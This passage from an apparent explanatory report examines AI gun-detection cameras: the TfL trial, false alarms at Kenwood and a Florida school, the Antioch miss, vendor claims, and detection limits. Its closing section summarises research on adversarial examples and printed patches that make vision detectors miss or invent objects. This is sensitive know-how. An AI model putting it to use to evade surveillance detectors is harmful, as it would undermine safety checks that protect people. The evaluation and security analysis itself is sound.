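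Either way, six alerts is a low number. TfL deployed the fare evasion alerts last, and those were running by November 2022, so the weapon alerts were probably active for about 11 months. Even if all six were false, the whole station produced only about one false alarm every two months. Less encouragingly, the number could be low because the software rarely recognised a weapon of any kind on those cameras.

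TfL staff watched several hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the software had missed. They used those incidents to improve the models, and fare evasion alerts then rose sharply. They could do this because people dodge fares at Willesden Green every day. Weapons appear too rarely at any one station for anyone to collect enough missed cases to do the same.

A system that sends no alerts may also be broken. Early in the project, a graphics processor failed, and some alerts did not appear until TfL noticed and the supplier replaced the device. On another occasion, the system was offline for several days because a SIM card had reached its data limit. TfL then set up reports to show when cameras or software stopped working. Any site that relies on a weapon alarm needs something similar, because the dashboard looks the same when the system has failed as when there is no weapon to detect.

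Two other types of alert from the trial are relevant to weapon detection. The software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL switched off alerts about scooters and unfolded bikes after they reached 644. TfL also wanted to detect aggression but lacked the training data, so it used the software to detect raised arms instead. This produced 66 alerts, some perhaps from simulations, in a year with no reported workplace violence at the station, which is more evidence that posture is a poor guide to intent.

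According to TfL's presentation, supervisors acknowledged over 60% of the alerts and marked only 1% as invalid. One per cent of 19,000 is 190, which seems low given that the 644 bike and scooter alerts included, in TfL's words, "high numbers of false alerts". Supervisors used the dashboard voluntarily, and some acknowledged alerts hours or days late. TfL eventually had the software acknowledge any alert left unanswered for an hour. The 1% is therefore a measure of how often busy staff marked alerts as invalid rather than a reliable error rate. Another practical worry is that a weapon alert would have appeared on the same dashboard as dozens of alerts about people sitting on benches or standing over the yellow line.

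### Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. According to Undark, he fired ten shots within 17 seconds. Omnilert's software was active at the school but raised no alert.

According to news reports, the gun was not visible from the cameras' positions. Omnilert made a narrower claim to Undark, acknowledging that there were cameras at the location but saying that the attacker did not brandish the gun in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". Another camera may therefore have recorded the gun without the software examining its footage. Omnilert has since advised the district and other schools to enable detection on every eligible camera where feasible, which suggests that coverage at Antioch was incomplete.

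If Omnilert's account is right, the detector never received an image of the gun, so the shooting can't be used to judge how well it recognises guns. It does show a weakness of recall as a measure, which is that it counts only weapons in view. A vendor could truthfully report 95% recall for a school where half the corridors have no camera running the software, so a buyer also needs to know how much of the school is covered.

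A camera in the right place might not have prevented the shooting either. If the gun had come into view with the first shot, Omnilert's advertised response time of about five seconds would have left 12 seconds. That would have been enough time to lock some doors or sound an alarm, but not for anyone to reach the cafeteria from outside. An alert would have helped more if the attacker had carried the gun openly for some time before firing.

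### Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a lift home after football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a packet of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software produced an alert, and less than 20 minutes later police were pointing guns at the four boys.

The main times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools. Those marked "alleged" come from the students' later complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

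| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in Allen's hand, with a confidence score of 90% (alleged). Omnilert's monitoring team reviews the image and passes it on. |
| 7:04 | The alert reaches school staff and police. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct. |
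| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers (alleged). |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the police search, but the district's timeline and the complaint both put it before the search.

The complaint, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), alleges that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them and their backpacks. They found no weapon. One officer allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". Police body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, which supports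 the basic account.

The alleged 90% is a confidence score, which only ranks detections. It does not mean that nine out of ten objects with that score are guns.

### Why the packet looked like a gun

The company and the state's investigators explain the error differently. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesman blames the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen was holding it. He says the image looks like a gun even to most people who know it isn't one. Allen, whom police showed the image, disagrees, saying, "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy.

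Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet. The Baltimore Banner quotes the finding that he was holding an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

The two explanations may describe the same mistake. A detector's box around a small object in a hand usually includes part of the hand, and most guns in its training pictures are being held. A hand in the right position with something short sticking out of it could therefore raise the score, whatever the object is. If so, adding crisp packets to the training images as hard negatives would fix only part of the problem, because the next student may hold a phone or a glove the same way.

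Omnilert's reviewer made the same mistake as the software, but the district's reviewers got it right within two minutes. According to the complaint, they recognised the object as a packet of crisps. The spokesman told the newspaper that the school officials received a short video as well as the image, and a few seconds of movement may have been enough to identify the object. The two teams may also have had different instructions, since a vendor's reviewer who is unsure can pass an image on and leave the decision to the customer.

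### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

The system had cancelled its mistaken alert by 7:06. The police came because the principal opened the original alert and contacted the school resource officer 11 minutes after the cancellation. Whether she knew about the cancellation matters a great deal to the lawsuit. The students' lawyers say she overrode it, but the inspector general reports that she opened the alert from a text message, paused the video to enlarge it, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

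A district spokeswoman first told The Baltimore Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. She later said that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security office. If she was unsure of the procedure days after the event, the principal may well have been unsure too when looking at a picture of an apparent gun.

The inspector general could not verify that the district had trained its principals before it activated the system, because it supplied no attendance logs. Staff had received no individual training. The report recommends that the district:

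- review how many people receive each alert
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- train executive staff and police on the alert procedure twice a year

The district said it would adopt these recommendations and that it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025. The app seems the most useful change, because it could show the cancellation on top of the picture instead of in a separate message. But a few weeks after Kenwood, another Omnilert alert sent officers to a school in the same district. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that police searched Parkville High School on a Friday evening, while staff moved students to another area, and found no threat.

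### The question of bias

Allen and his three friends are Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. The investigation found no bias, on the grounds that the software examines moving objects and does not consider race or gender.

That describes the software's design, but a detector that never receives information about race can still make more errors on some people than on others, for example if a dark object stands out less against a darker hand. To find out whether this happens, investigators would have to compare false alarm rates for people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light. Neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison in its account of the findings.

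Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white students. Testing the software could not answer that question, because even if a detector is fair, people can treat its errors unequally.

### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students filed suit in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence, and want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. They also allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, and that the principal and the resource officer exchanged laughing messages afterwards. No court has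 ruled on these claims.

Omnilert has changed its tone since 2025, when it told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed". In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company apologises to the students but defends its approach. It says it sends trained reviewers anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also points out that district staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, and argues that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment on the suit. In 2025, the then superintendent said the program had done its job by prompting people to look, and the police called their response appropriate given the information they had.

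WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the suit cites the inspector general as finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The Baltimore Banner instead describes the finding as fewer than 1% of alerts requiring a call to the police. These are different claims, since some of the alerts that didn't require police involved replica weapons.

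The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, also told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That is consistent with the "thousands" of alerts that staff have received since 2023, because 12 a day comes to 2,160 over a 180-day school year. Engel presents the number as proof of danger. Spread over 7,000 cameras, it is one false positive per camera about every 580 days, which is a very low rate for an object detector. Both descriptions are fair, because even a low error rate per camera produces many mistaken alerts across a large district.

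### A clarinet in Florida

ZeroEyes' system flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown. The company's human reviewers apparently also mistook the clarinet for a gun. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes trains its software on more than 100 types of firearm.

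The principal's message to parents asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. Any reviewer would struggle to identify a dark tube held that way on a distant camera, and one who has only seconds to decide may reasonably choose to risk an unnecessary lockdown rather than miss a rifle. It was still a false alarm, and it reached the whole school.

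Seminole County, which runs the school, pays $250,000 for the service. Its officials called the system an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats. The system may deter people, but showing this would require comparing gun incidents at similar schools with and without it, and such incidents are so rare that a single district could wait decades for a clear result.

### Real guns and the vendors' figures

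Camera systems have apparently found real guns too. Carder (2026) reports in a trade magazine article, *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, that an AI detection system in one district identified six real firearms. This count alone is not enough to tell how many guns the system missed or whether staff would have found the six anyway. The Baltimore County councilman who asked for a review after Kenwood said that officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to "prevent bad outcomes", but the district's statement gives no details of them.

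False alarms probably get more publicity than successes. When a school locks down over a clarinet, every parent hears about it the same day, but a school that takes a pistol from a teenager may have legal reasons to keep the case private. The small number of documented successes is therefore weak evidence that the systems rarely work. However, vendors have good reason to publicise their successes and could describe more of them without naming students.

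Vendors mostly publish totals. Omnilert told Undark that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software. ZeroEyes is active in 43 states, according to Jacobs, and the transport authority for the Las Vegas area has installed it in all its transit centres. In a June announcement, ZeroEyes (2026) claimed "thousands of accurate firearm detections". Its January figure of more than 1,000 seems to have included fake guns.

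ZeroEyes gives more specific figures for 2026, with about 4,000 alerts and more than 160 police apprehensions. If the apprehension figure is right, the company's alerts regularly lead police to people they consider worth stopping. Baltimore County's record doesn't show this, although the two systems' figures measure different things.

The figures do not establish how many of those people had a real gun. Police also briefly apprehended Allen, who had crisps rather than a gun. Nor do the figures establish recall, even if all 160 people were carrying real guns in view of a camera. If 200 people did so at ZeroEyes' sites that year, the system led police to 80% of them, but if 1,600 did, it led police to only 10%. ZeroEyes would report the same 160 in both cases, and it cannot know which is closer to the truth because its reviewers see only what the software flags.

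The figures can't give a false alarm rate either, because that would require the number of false alerts, the number of cameras and the hours they ran. The figures also don't show what would have happened without the system, since a bystander might have called the police about some of the same people.

### Who has checked the systems independently

A year after the Antioch shooting, Undark looked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detection works, in schools or anywhere else, and found none. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in practice.

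In 2024, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil searched about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapon identification. Only 13 dealt with computer vision for detecting weapons in schools and other public places, and the team found a lack of studies on specific educational settings.

Maryland's inspector general examined how one district handled its alerts but did not measure what the software missed. TfL's review is more credible on awkward matters such as outages and scooters because TfL is a customer rather than a vendor, but it has published no numbers from its weapon test. ZeroEyes cites a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits the legal liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology. The company describes this as government recognition that its product is effective, but gives no error rates with the claim.

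The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes an ongoing two-year study, required by state law, to identify ways of detecting deadly weapons in public middle and high schools and reporting them quickly to police. The first year was spent recording which systems the schools already use. Published reports will leave out information about individual schools and districts, which state law protects. This is understandable, because a list of schools without detection would help an attacker, but it will also make it harder for districts to learn from each other's false alarms.

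### Whether the systems are worth using

The best argument for the vendors is that schools already own cameras nobody watches, and software that examines all of them can only add to what staff would have noticed, provided the school keeps its other precautions. Omnilert and ZeroEyes both present their products as one security measure among several. A reviewer can dismiss a false detection in seconds, while a missed gun may lead to deaths, so it makes sense to set a low detection threshold and let reviewers sort out the errors. On this view, Kenwood was a failure of communication, and the remedy is to make sure everyone is told when an alert is cancelled.

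Small school districts have a further reason to buy the software, because they cannot pay someone to watch their car parks all day. Meade, a Kansas district with about 350 students and 40 staff, bought ZeroEyes with a state grant. Its superintendent hopes to identify a threat before it enters the building. The software is most useful when an attacker walks across a car park openly carrying a rifle.

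Critics respond that false alarms do harm once a reviewer passes them on. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer, told Undark that the systems are "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines". An alert gives a school official or police officer a reason to search a student, and school discipline and policing already fall more heavily on Black and Hispanic students, according to existing data. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology adds that the money could have gone to something more effective, and that feeling watched harms students.

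A 2022 paper from Johns Hopkins and Washington University in St. Louis found lower maths scores and fewer college enrolments in schools with more surveillance, such as metal detectors and cameras. This is weak evidence about the effects of gun detection software, because the study did not examine it and schools with more violence probably install more surveillance.

The critics have a stronger case about what happens after an alert. The vendors' argument depends on a false alarm taking only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but at Kenwood one put four teenagers in danger for several minutes. How often that happens depends less on the detector's error rate than on who can call the police in response to an alert, which a school can control without changing the software. Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, compares the cameras with a walk-through metal detector.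 When a metal detector beeps, everyone knows that a second check comes next, but he has no idea what the equivalent is for a camera.

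## Hidden, unusual and disguised weapons

A second check like the one Gilbert describes can begin only after an alert, and some weapons never trigger one. This can happen even if the person carrying the weapon knows nothing about the software. The step at which detection fails depends on why the weapon is hard to recognise.

| Weapon | Where detection fails | Whether more training helps |
|---|---|---|
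| Concealed or outside the camera's view | At the camera, which records no part of the weapon | No |
| Mostly covered by the hand | At feature extraction, because few pixels of the weapon remain, so the box scores below the threshold | Partly |
| Of a shape or colour rare in the training data | At labelling, because the weapon resembles no training example closely | Yes, with pictures of similar weapons |
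| Disguised | At labelling, or at human review if the software does flag it | Only if its pictures differ from those of the harmless object |

### Out of sight

A detector can't find a weapon that the camera didn't record, whatever its threshold setting. In FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*, Christopher Heilig, an executive at the vendor ZeroEyes, acknowledges that the system "wouldn't detect a concealed weapon". He adds that in past attacks the gun was usually in the attacker's hand on the way into the building. If he is right, cameras at the entrances have a fair chance of detecting it. But he gives no figures, and in the crime recordings that Grega and colleagues reviewed, attackers kept the weapon hidden most of the time.

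Detection software can miss a gun that is far from the camera, just as it can miss a concealed one. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) includes two accounts of the Antioch case. Omnilert says the gun was never in view of a camera running its software, but CNN reported that the attacker was too far from the cameras. A sharper camera could help detect a distant gun, but not one outside the frame.

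### Mostly covered by the hand

A hand around a pistol often leaves only the barrel visible, and the detector may then score the detection below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of these guns but also cause more false alarms.

One remedy is to search for parts of a weapon separately. *Firearm Detection and Segmentation Using an Ensemble of Semantic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a system in which each network detects one component, so the system can still find a weapon when some of its parts are covered. The researchers tested it on 48 staged images of a person with a rifle, which was partly hidden in some images by clothing or by the person's grip. The system detected the rifle in 38 of them, or 79%. Its box overlapped the correct one by at least half in only 19 images, so a test with the usual overlap requirement would have given a much lower score. Searching for parts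 probably works better for rifles than for pistols, because a hand covers less of a rifle.

A detector can use the position of a person's arms, which are often visible even when the gun is not. *DeepGun* (Singh, Deniz and colleagues, 2025) combines the positions of 20 points on the arms and hands with a picture of each hand, whose size is adjusted to the person's distance from the camera. The system had a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 74.0%, so it missed about one gun in four.

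Posture can also correct a false positive. In one image from *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector mistook a student's book for a gun until the researchers added information about the student's pose. This is a single example, and the clarinet case in Florida suggests that posture can mislead a detector too.

### Unusual shapes and colours

A detector may give a low score to a weapon that is large in the image, in focus and fully visible, because it was trained on weapons that look different. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens with oddly shaped firearms, and one study cited on the subject covers a different topic.

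Nguyen, Hoang and Le (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning Models for Weapon Detection in Public Environments*, write that an earlier method can detect guns with "unusual shapes and sizes". The method comes from *Deep multi-level feature pyramids* (Lim, Al Jobayer and colleagues, 2021), a paper on "non-canonical" firearm detection. "Non-canonical" here refers to how the gun appears on camera, such as at an awkward angle or a small size, not to its design.

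The team labelled more than 2,500 frames from 250 videos and used them to train M2Det, a one-stage detector. They made three changes to it:

- They combined fine detail from the early layers with the more complex patterns from later ones.
- They changed the penalty for badly placed boxes to one based on IoU.
- They used focal loss, a penalty that makes training concentrate on examples the model still gets wrong.

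The detector was 87.42% accurate on a surveillance test set. The 250 videos appear to be those that Lim and colleagues described in 2019, in which every gun is the same type of replica, an all-black pistol. If so, training covered many angles, distances and lighting conditions but only one shape and colour of gun.

Differences between ordinary types of gun give some indirect evidence. The 2019 paper cites an early classifier, trained on 2,535 pictures from the Internet Movie Firearms Database, that was reportedly 93% accurate overall but 58% accurate on revolvers and 46% on rifles. The test had only 218 pictures and used non-standard measures, so the exact figures mean little. Corral-Sanz et al. found the opposite pattern, with higher recall for long guns than for handguns. How well a detector recognises a type of gun probably depends more on its training pictures than on the type itself.

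Training pictures are often unevenly distributed across weapon types. The training set that Nguyen and colleagues used has more than 3,000 knives and about 1,000 rifles, but only about 500 objects labelled "handgun". Others are labelled "pistol" or simply "gun", so the total number of handguns is unclear. They used focal loss to compensate for the imbalance and reported an mAP of 96.5, but an average over all types can be high even when the score for a rare type is poor. Commercial training sets may be broader. TechSpot gives a figure of more than 100 firearm types for ZeroEyes, but this doesn't show how many pictures there are of each.

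Dumitru and Spînu put firearms, blades and blunt objects into a single "weapon" category, partly because they expect this to help the model generalise. An odd-looking gun can then be detected without matching a particular subtype, although it still has to resemble something in the training set.

Another approach is to treat a gun as an anomaly, since guns are rare in public places. A model that has learned what people normally hold could flag a weapon unlike any it had seen, but it would also flag an unfamiliar musical instrument. It is unclear whether *DeepGun* works this way, because Singh and colleagues write in one place that their network learns from firearm images and in another that it learns from normal ones. Only a model trained on normal images could flag unfamiliar weapons as anomalies.

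Vision-language models have more varied training, but they also do worse on rare objects. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on objects they had received no special training to detect. The models scored 79% to 82% on products with many pictures online, but only 30% to 32% on specialised equipment with fewer than 500 pictures. The comparison did not focus on weapons, and newer models may do better. Even 30% is an improvement on a conventional detector, which cannot name a category missing from its training.

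### Toys and replicas

A replica is a harmless object that looks dangerous, the reverse of a disguised weapon. Detectors tend to flag replicas, and some developers train them to do so. When Lim and colleagues added their staged footage of replicas to the Granada pictures of guns, AP on 45 frames of real crime rose from 28.1 to 44.2. Much of the gain probably came from the footage's surveillance viewpoint. But if pictures of replicas help a detector find real guns, it probably cannot tell the two apart.

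Vendors also count replicas as detections, though they don't always make this clear. ZeroEyes told Undark that its count of more than 1,000 included fake guns. But according to The Washington Post, a spokesperson said the product had detected more than 1,000 "weapons" in three years, which most readers would take to mean real ones.

Tyndall Air Force Base, which uses ZeroEyes, says that the system sends an alert if something "even remotely resembles a gun", and that it can mistake tools and equipment for firearms.

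An alert about a toy weapon usually counts as a false alarm because no real weapon is present, but security staff may still want it. Singh and colleagues point out that carrying even a replica in public can cause alarm and have legal consequences. A guard might also prefer to check, because real and fake guns are hard to tell apart by sight. Emory University (2018) reports a study in which only 41% of children aged 7 to 17 identified the real gun in side-by-side photographs of real and fake ones. Trained adults should do better, but CCTV images are much less clear than those photographs.

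### When two objects give the same picture

If a weapon and a harmless object produce exactly the same image, a program that uses only that image must flag both or neither, no matter how much it is trained.

Most disguises are imperfect, so some pictures give the weapon away. The total variation distance measures how far two sets of pictures differ. Let P be the probability distribution of pictures of the disguised weapon, and Q the distribution of pictures of the harmless object it resembles. For any group of pictures A, P(A) is the chance that a picture of the weapon belongs to the group, and Q(A) is the same chance for the harmless object. The distance is the largest gap between the two that any choice of A can produce:

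TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pictures in common.

Now let A be all the pictures that make a given detector raise an alert. P(A) is then its recall for the disguised weapon. Q(A) is its false-alarm rate, meaning here the share of pictures of the harmless object that raise an alert. The gap between them cannot exceed the largest possible gap, so:

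recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

With a distance of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall is at most 61%.

Suppose that 60% of the weapon's pictures show a detail that the harmless object never has, and 60% of the harmless object's pictures show a detail that rules out the weapon. The remaining 40% of each set look exactly alike. The distance is then 0.6, and the table below shows the best a detector can do. The last column assumes that the cameras record the harmless object 10,000 times a year.

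| Pictures that raise an alert | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that must show the weapon | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| Those, plus one in 40 of the ambiguous ones | 61% | 1% | 100 |
| Those, plus all the ambiguous ones | 100% | 40% | 4,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the limit applies to every detector. Neither a larger network nor sharpening software can increase the distance, because both start from the same pixels. Shrinking the frame can reduce it by erasing details that distinguish the two objects. A better camera, a second viewpoint or a longer clip can increase it by adding information.

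### The price of flagging every look-alike

In this example, a site that wants to catch every disguised weapon has to accept 4,000 false alarms a year. Training a detector on hard negatives reduces false alarms but makes it miss more disguised weapons.

Flagging everything would be the better choice if each false alarm only took a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer has the same ambiguous picture as the software. Dismissing all 4,000 pictures would also mean dismissing any disguised weapon that looks the same, while passing them on would send police to people holding toys or tools.

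An officer who mistakes a replica for a real gun may kill the person carrying it. CBS News' *86 people carrying fake or toy guns killed by police* reports that US police shot and killed 43 people carrying fake guns in 2015 and another 43 in 2016. Four of the 86 were under 17. The figures are old and cover police shootings in general, not specifically those that followed a software alert.

### Can context settle it?

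Vendors reply that the rest of the scene usually makes clear to both the software and the reviewer what an object is. In *Why Our Platform Flagged a Toy Blaster*, Ashok (2026) makes this case for Ambient.ai, whose detection system uses a vision-language model. At a customer's site, children in *Star Wars* costumes carried plastic blasters through a crowded lobby, and the system raised a high-severity alert for a person brandishing a firearm. The alert also described costumes, a public gathering and a "prop weapon". A person closed it about two minutes later.

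This is a good reply in principle, because the limit depends on everything in the picture. A crowd posing for photographs can help to distinguish a toy from a gun even when they look the same. But the system still raised the alert. Ashok writes that it could have dismissed the blaster automatically, but that the company requires a person to decide because wrongly dismissing a real weapon would be far worse. Context therefore saved the reviewer time but did not reduce the number of alerts.

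The example also involves a harmless object in a harmless setting, so the context pointed to the right answer. A disguised weapon in that lobby could have come with the same reassuring description, making the reviewer more likely to dismiss it. Ashok gives no figures on how often reviewers wrongly dismiss real guns.

At the Florida school, the context made the student's clarinet look more like a gun to a reviewer who didn't know about the school's dress-up day. According to the police report quoted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), the student held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle" and wore camouflage and a tactical vest. He was dressed as a film character for the themed day.

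The flagged image may have been clear enough to reveal the mistake. The Washington Post reports that dispatchers told the officer, after a closer look at the image, that the rifle might be a band instrument. News 6 describes this as a review of the school's security cameras, so the dispatchers may have had more footage. If the Post's account is right, the first reviewer erred because of haste or caution rather than poor image quality, and a few more seconds of review might have prevented the lockdown.

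ZeroEyes doesn't regard it as a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the newspaper that sending police was better than not sending them, and that school and police officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a reviewer who has just seen a computer's gun alert and been told that seconds matter will lean towards calling the object a weapon. Both accounts imply that reviewers issue alerts in doubtful cases. This makes them more likely to catch a disguised weapon that the software has flagged, but they can't be relied on to stop false alarms.

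A site also can't assume that people will notice the weapons its software misses. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, only 52.6% of police trainees and experienced officers noticed a gun in full view on the passenger dashboard. They were busy dealing with a driver, so the result is more relevant to a guard or teacher with other things to attend to, who may not notice even an undisguised gun, let alone recognise a disguised one. It doesn't measure how well reviewers do, because they have a flagged image to examine.

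## Patterns made to mislead the software

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong result. Unlike a disguise, which can fool people as well as software, it need not fool a person. The change may be too faint to notice, or it may be an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that is visible to people but makes a model misread the scene it appears in.

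### How small changes add up

A very simple model is enough to show why adversarial examples can exist. Suppose a program has 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results to get a score for "gun":

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting an input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so shifting all 1,000 reduces it by 1.0.

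Many classifiers convert such a sum, s, into a confidence score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the score falls from 0.62 to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the program detects a gun before the change and nothing after it. A shift of 0.01 is two or three steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image, which few people would notice.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the score would typically change by about 0.03 (0.001 × √1000), roughly a thirtieth of the worst case. A detector can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

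A patch changes fewer inputs, but each by much more. In the same model, changing 20 inputs by 0.5 each also shifts the score by 1.0, though anyone would see the difference.

Real detectors are nonlinear, but they can behave almost linearly over a small range of inputs. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) credits this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues and notes that researchers still disagree about the cause. Some blame gaps in the training data, which can leave the boundary between two labels in the wrong place. Both explanations may be right, and a weapon detector trained on a few thousand pictures probably has many gaps in its training data.

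### Altered files and altered objects

Early attacks made software label a harmless object as a gun, miss a gun, or miss a person. An image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many angles, and as a turtle in only 2 (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues altered a photograph of a rifle so that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, stopped labelling it as a weapon (*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Thys used printed patches to hide people from a person detector (*Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, 2019).

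That attack changed only the image file, not the rifle. To do the same to CCTV, an attacker would have to alter the footage between the camera and the software. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that this means hacking into the camera system. That is a computer security problem, and an intruder with that much access could probably do more damage by simpler means. A physical attack, such as the turtle or a printed patch, needs no access to the system, but the pattern must still mislead the software after the camera has captured it.

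Athalye and colleagues picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's list of labels, so the turtle is not evidence that guns are easy to confuse with other things, though it is often taken as such. They also made a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and the classifier labelled it that way in 59 of 100 photographs. Both objects were harmless, so neither result shows that a pattern can hide a weapon.

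Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can work out which way each input moves the score, as in the example with 1,000 inputs. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and has to learn from its outputs, or build the attack against another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

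Attacks that learn from the software's answers take many queries. Ilyas and colleagues needed an average of about 25,000 queries per image to fool a standard research classifier, and 3.8 million when the altered image also had to work at different rotations. A weapon alarm in a school doesn't show its scores to passers-by, so this kind of attack looks impractical unless someone can get hold of the vendor's software.

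### Light, angle and distance

Patches that work well digitally often lose much of their effect when printed and filmed. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured this loss in a room with a few everyday objects, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. They filmed a printed patch made to suppress detections, then added a digital copy to images of the same scene.

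Under coloured light, the detector's mAP was 40 with the printed patch and 14 with the digital copy, even though the researchers had matched the colours as closely as they could. They put the discrepancy at about 64%. A lower score means a stronger patch, so the digital test greatly overstated the threat.

The printed patch stopped working when the picture was so overexposed that bright areas turned pure white. The detector then did as well as it did with no patch. The digital copy kept its effect at every brightness. Dimming the room made little difference to either version.

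The patch still worked when turned up to about 40 degrees in two directions, but only up to about 20 degrees in the third. These figures come from one indoor scene and an old detector, YOLOv3, which the patch was built to attack. They can't be applied directly to a station or a school, where conditions vary far more, but they are a good reason to distrust success rates from digital tests.

The printed patch in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) had less effect on objects further away and failed to suppress high-confidence detections. It worked on moving objects as long as the patch itself stayed still, but a pattern on a hand-held gun would move and blur with the gun.

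More recent patches are stronger. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a detector failed to find volunteers who walked around in front of it wearing printed patches. The effect was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres. The paper calls this a moderate distance, but most surveillance cameras are further than that from the people they record.

Video compression discards fine detail, so it should remove some of the faint pixel changes used in attacks on image files, but it is less likely to remove a patch. Zhang and colleagues expect patches to largely survive methods that clean up an image, including one based on JPEG compression, because patches contain larger blocks of colour.

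### Sixty patches in public places

The most realistic of these tests, and one of the oldest, comes from *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). Twenty volunteers photographed printed patches in public places, from whatever distances and angles they liked, producing 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. Each patch was meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there. The ten target objects included an apple, a suitcase and a person, but no weapons.

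The researchers designed the patches to mislead three detectors and tested every patch on all three. The table shows the share of patches that produced a false detection, first when the researchers inserted them digitally and then in the volunteers' photographs.

| False detection | Detector | Digital | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended object | The one attacked | 23–50% | 3–17% |
| The intended object | Another | 1–37% | 0–14% |
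| Any object | The one attacked | 70–89% | 20–43% |
| Any object | Another | 62–84% | 15–39% |

The patches' success at making the attacked detector report the intended object fell by between two thirds and nine tenths from the digital test to the photographs. Part of that drop occurred because the patches usually filled less of the picture in the photographs. Only 15 photographs showed a patch from a very steep angle, and no detector reported the intended object in any of them.

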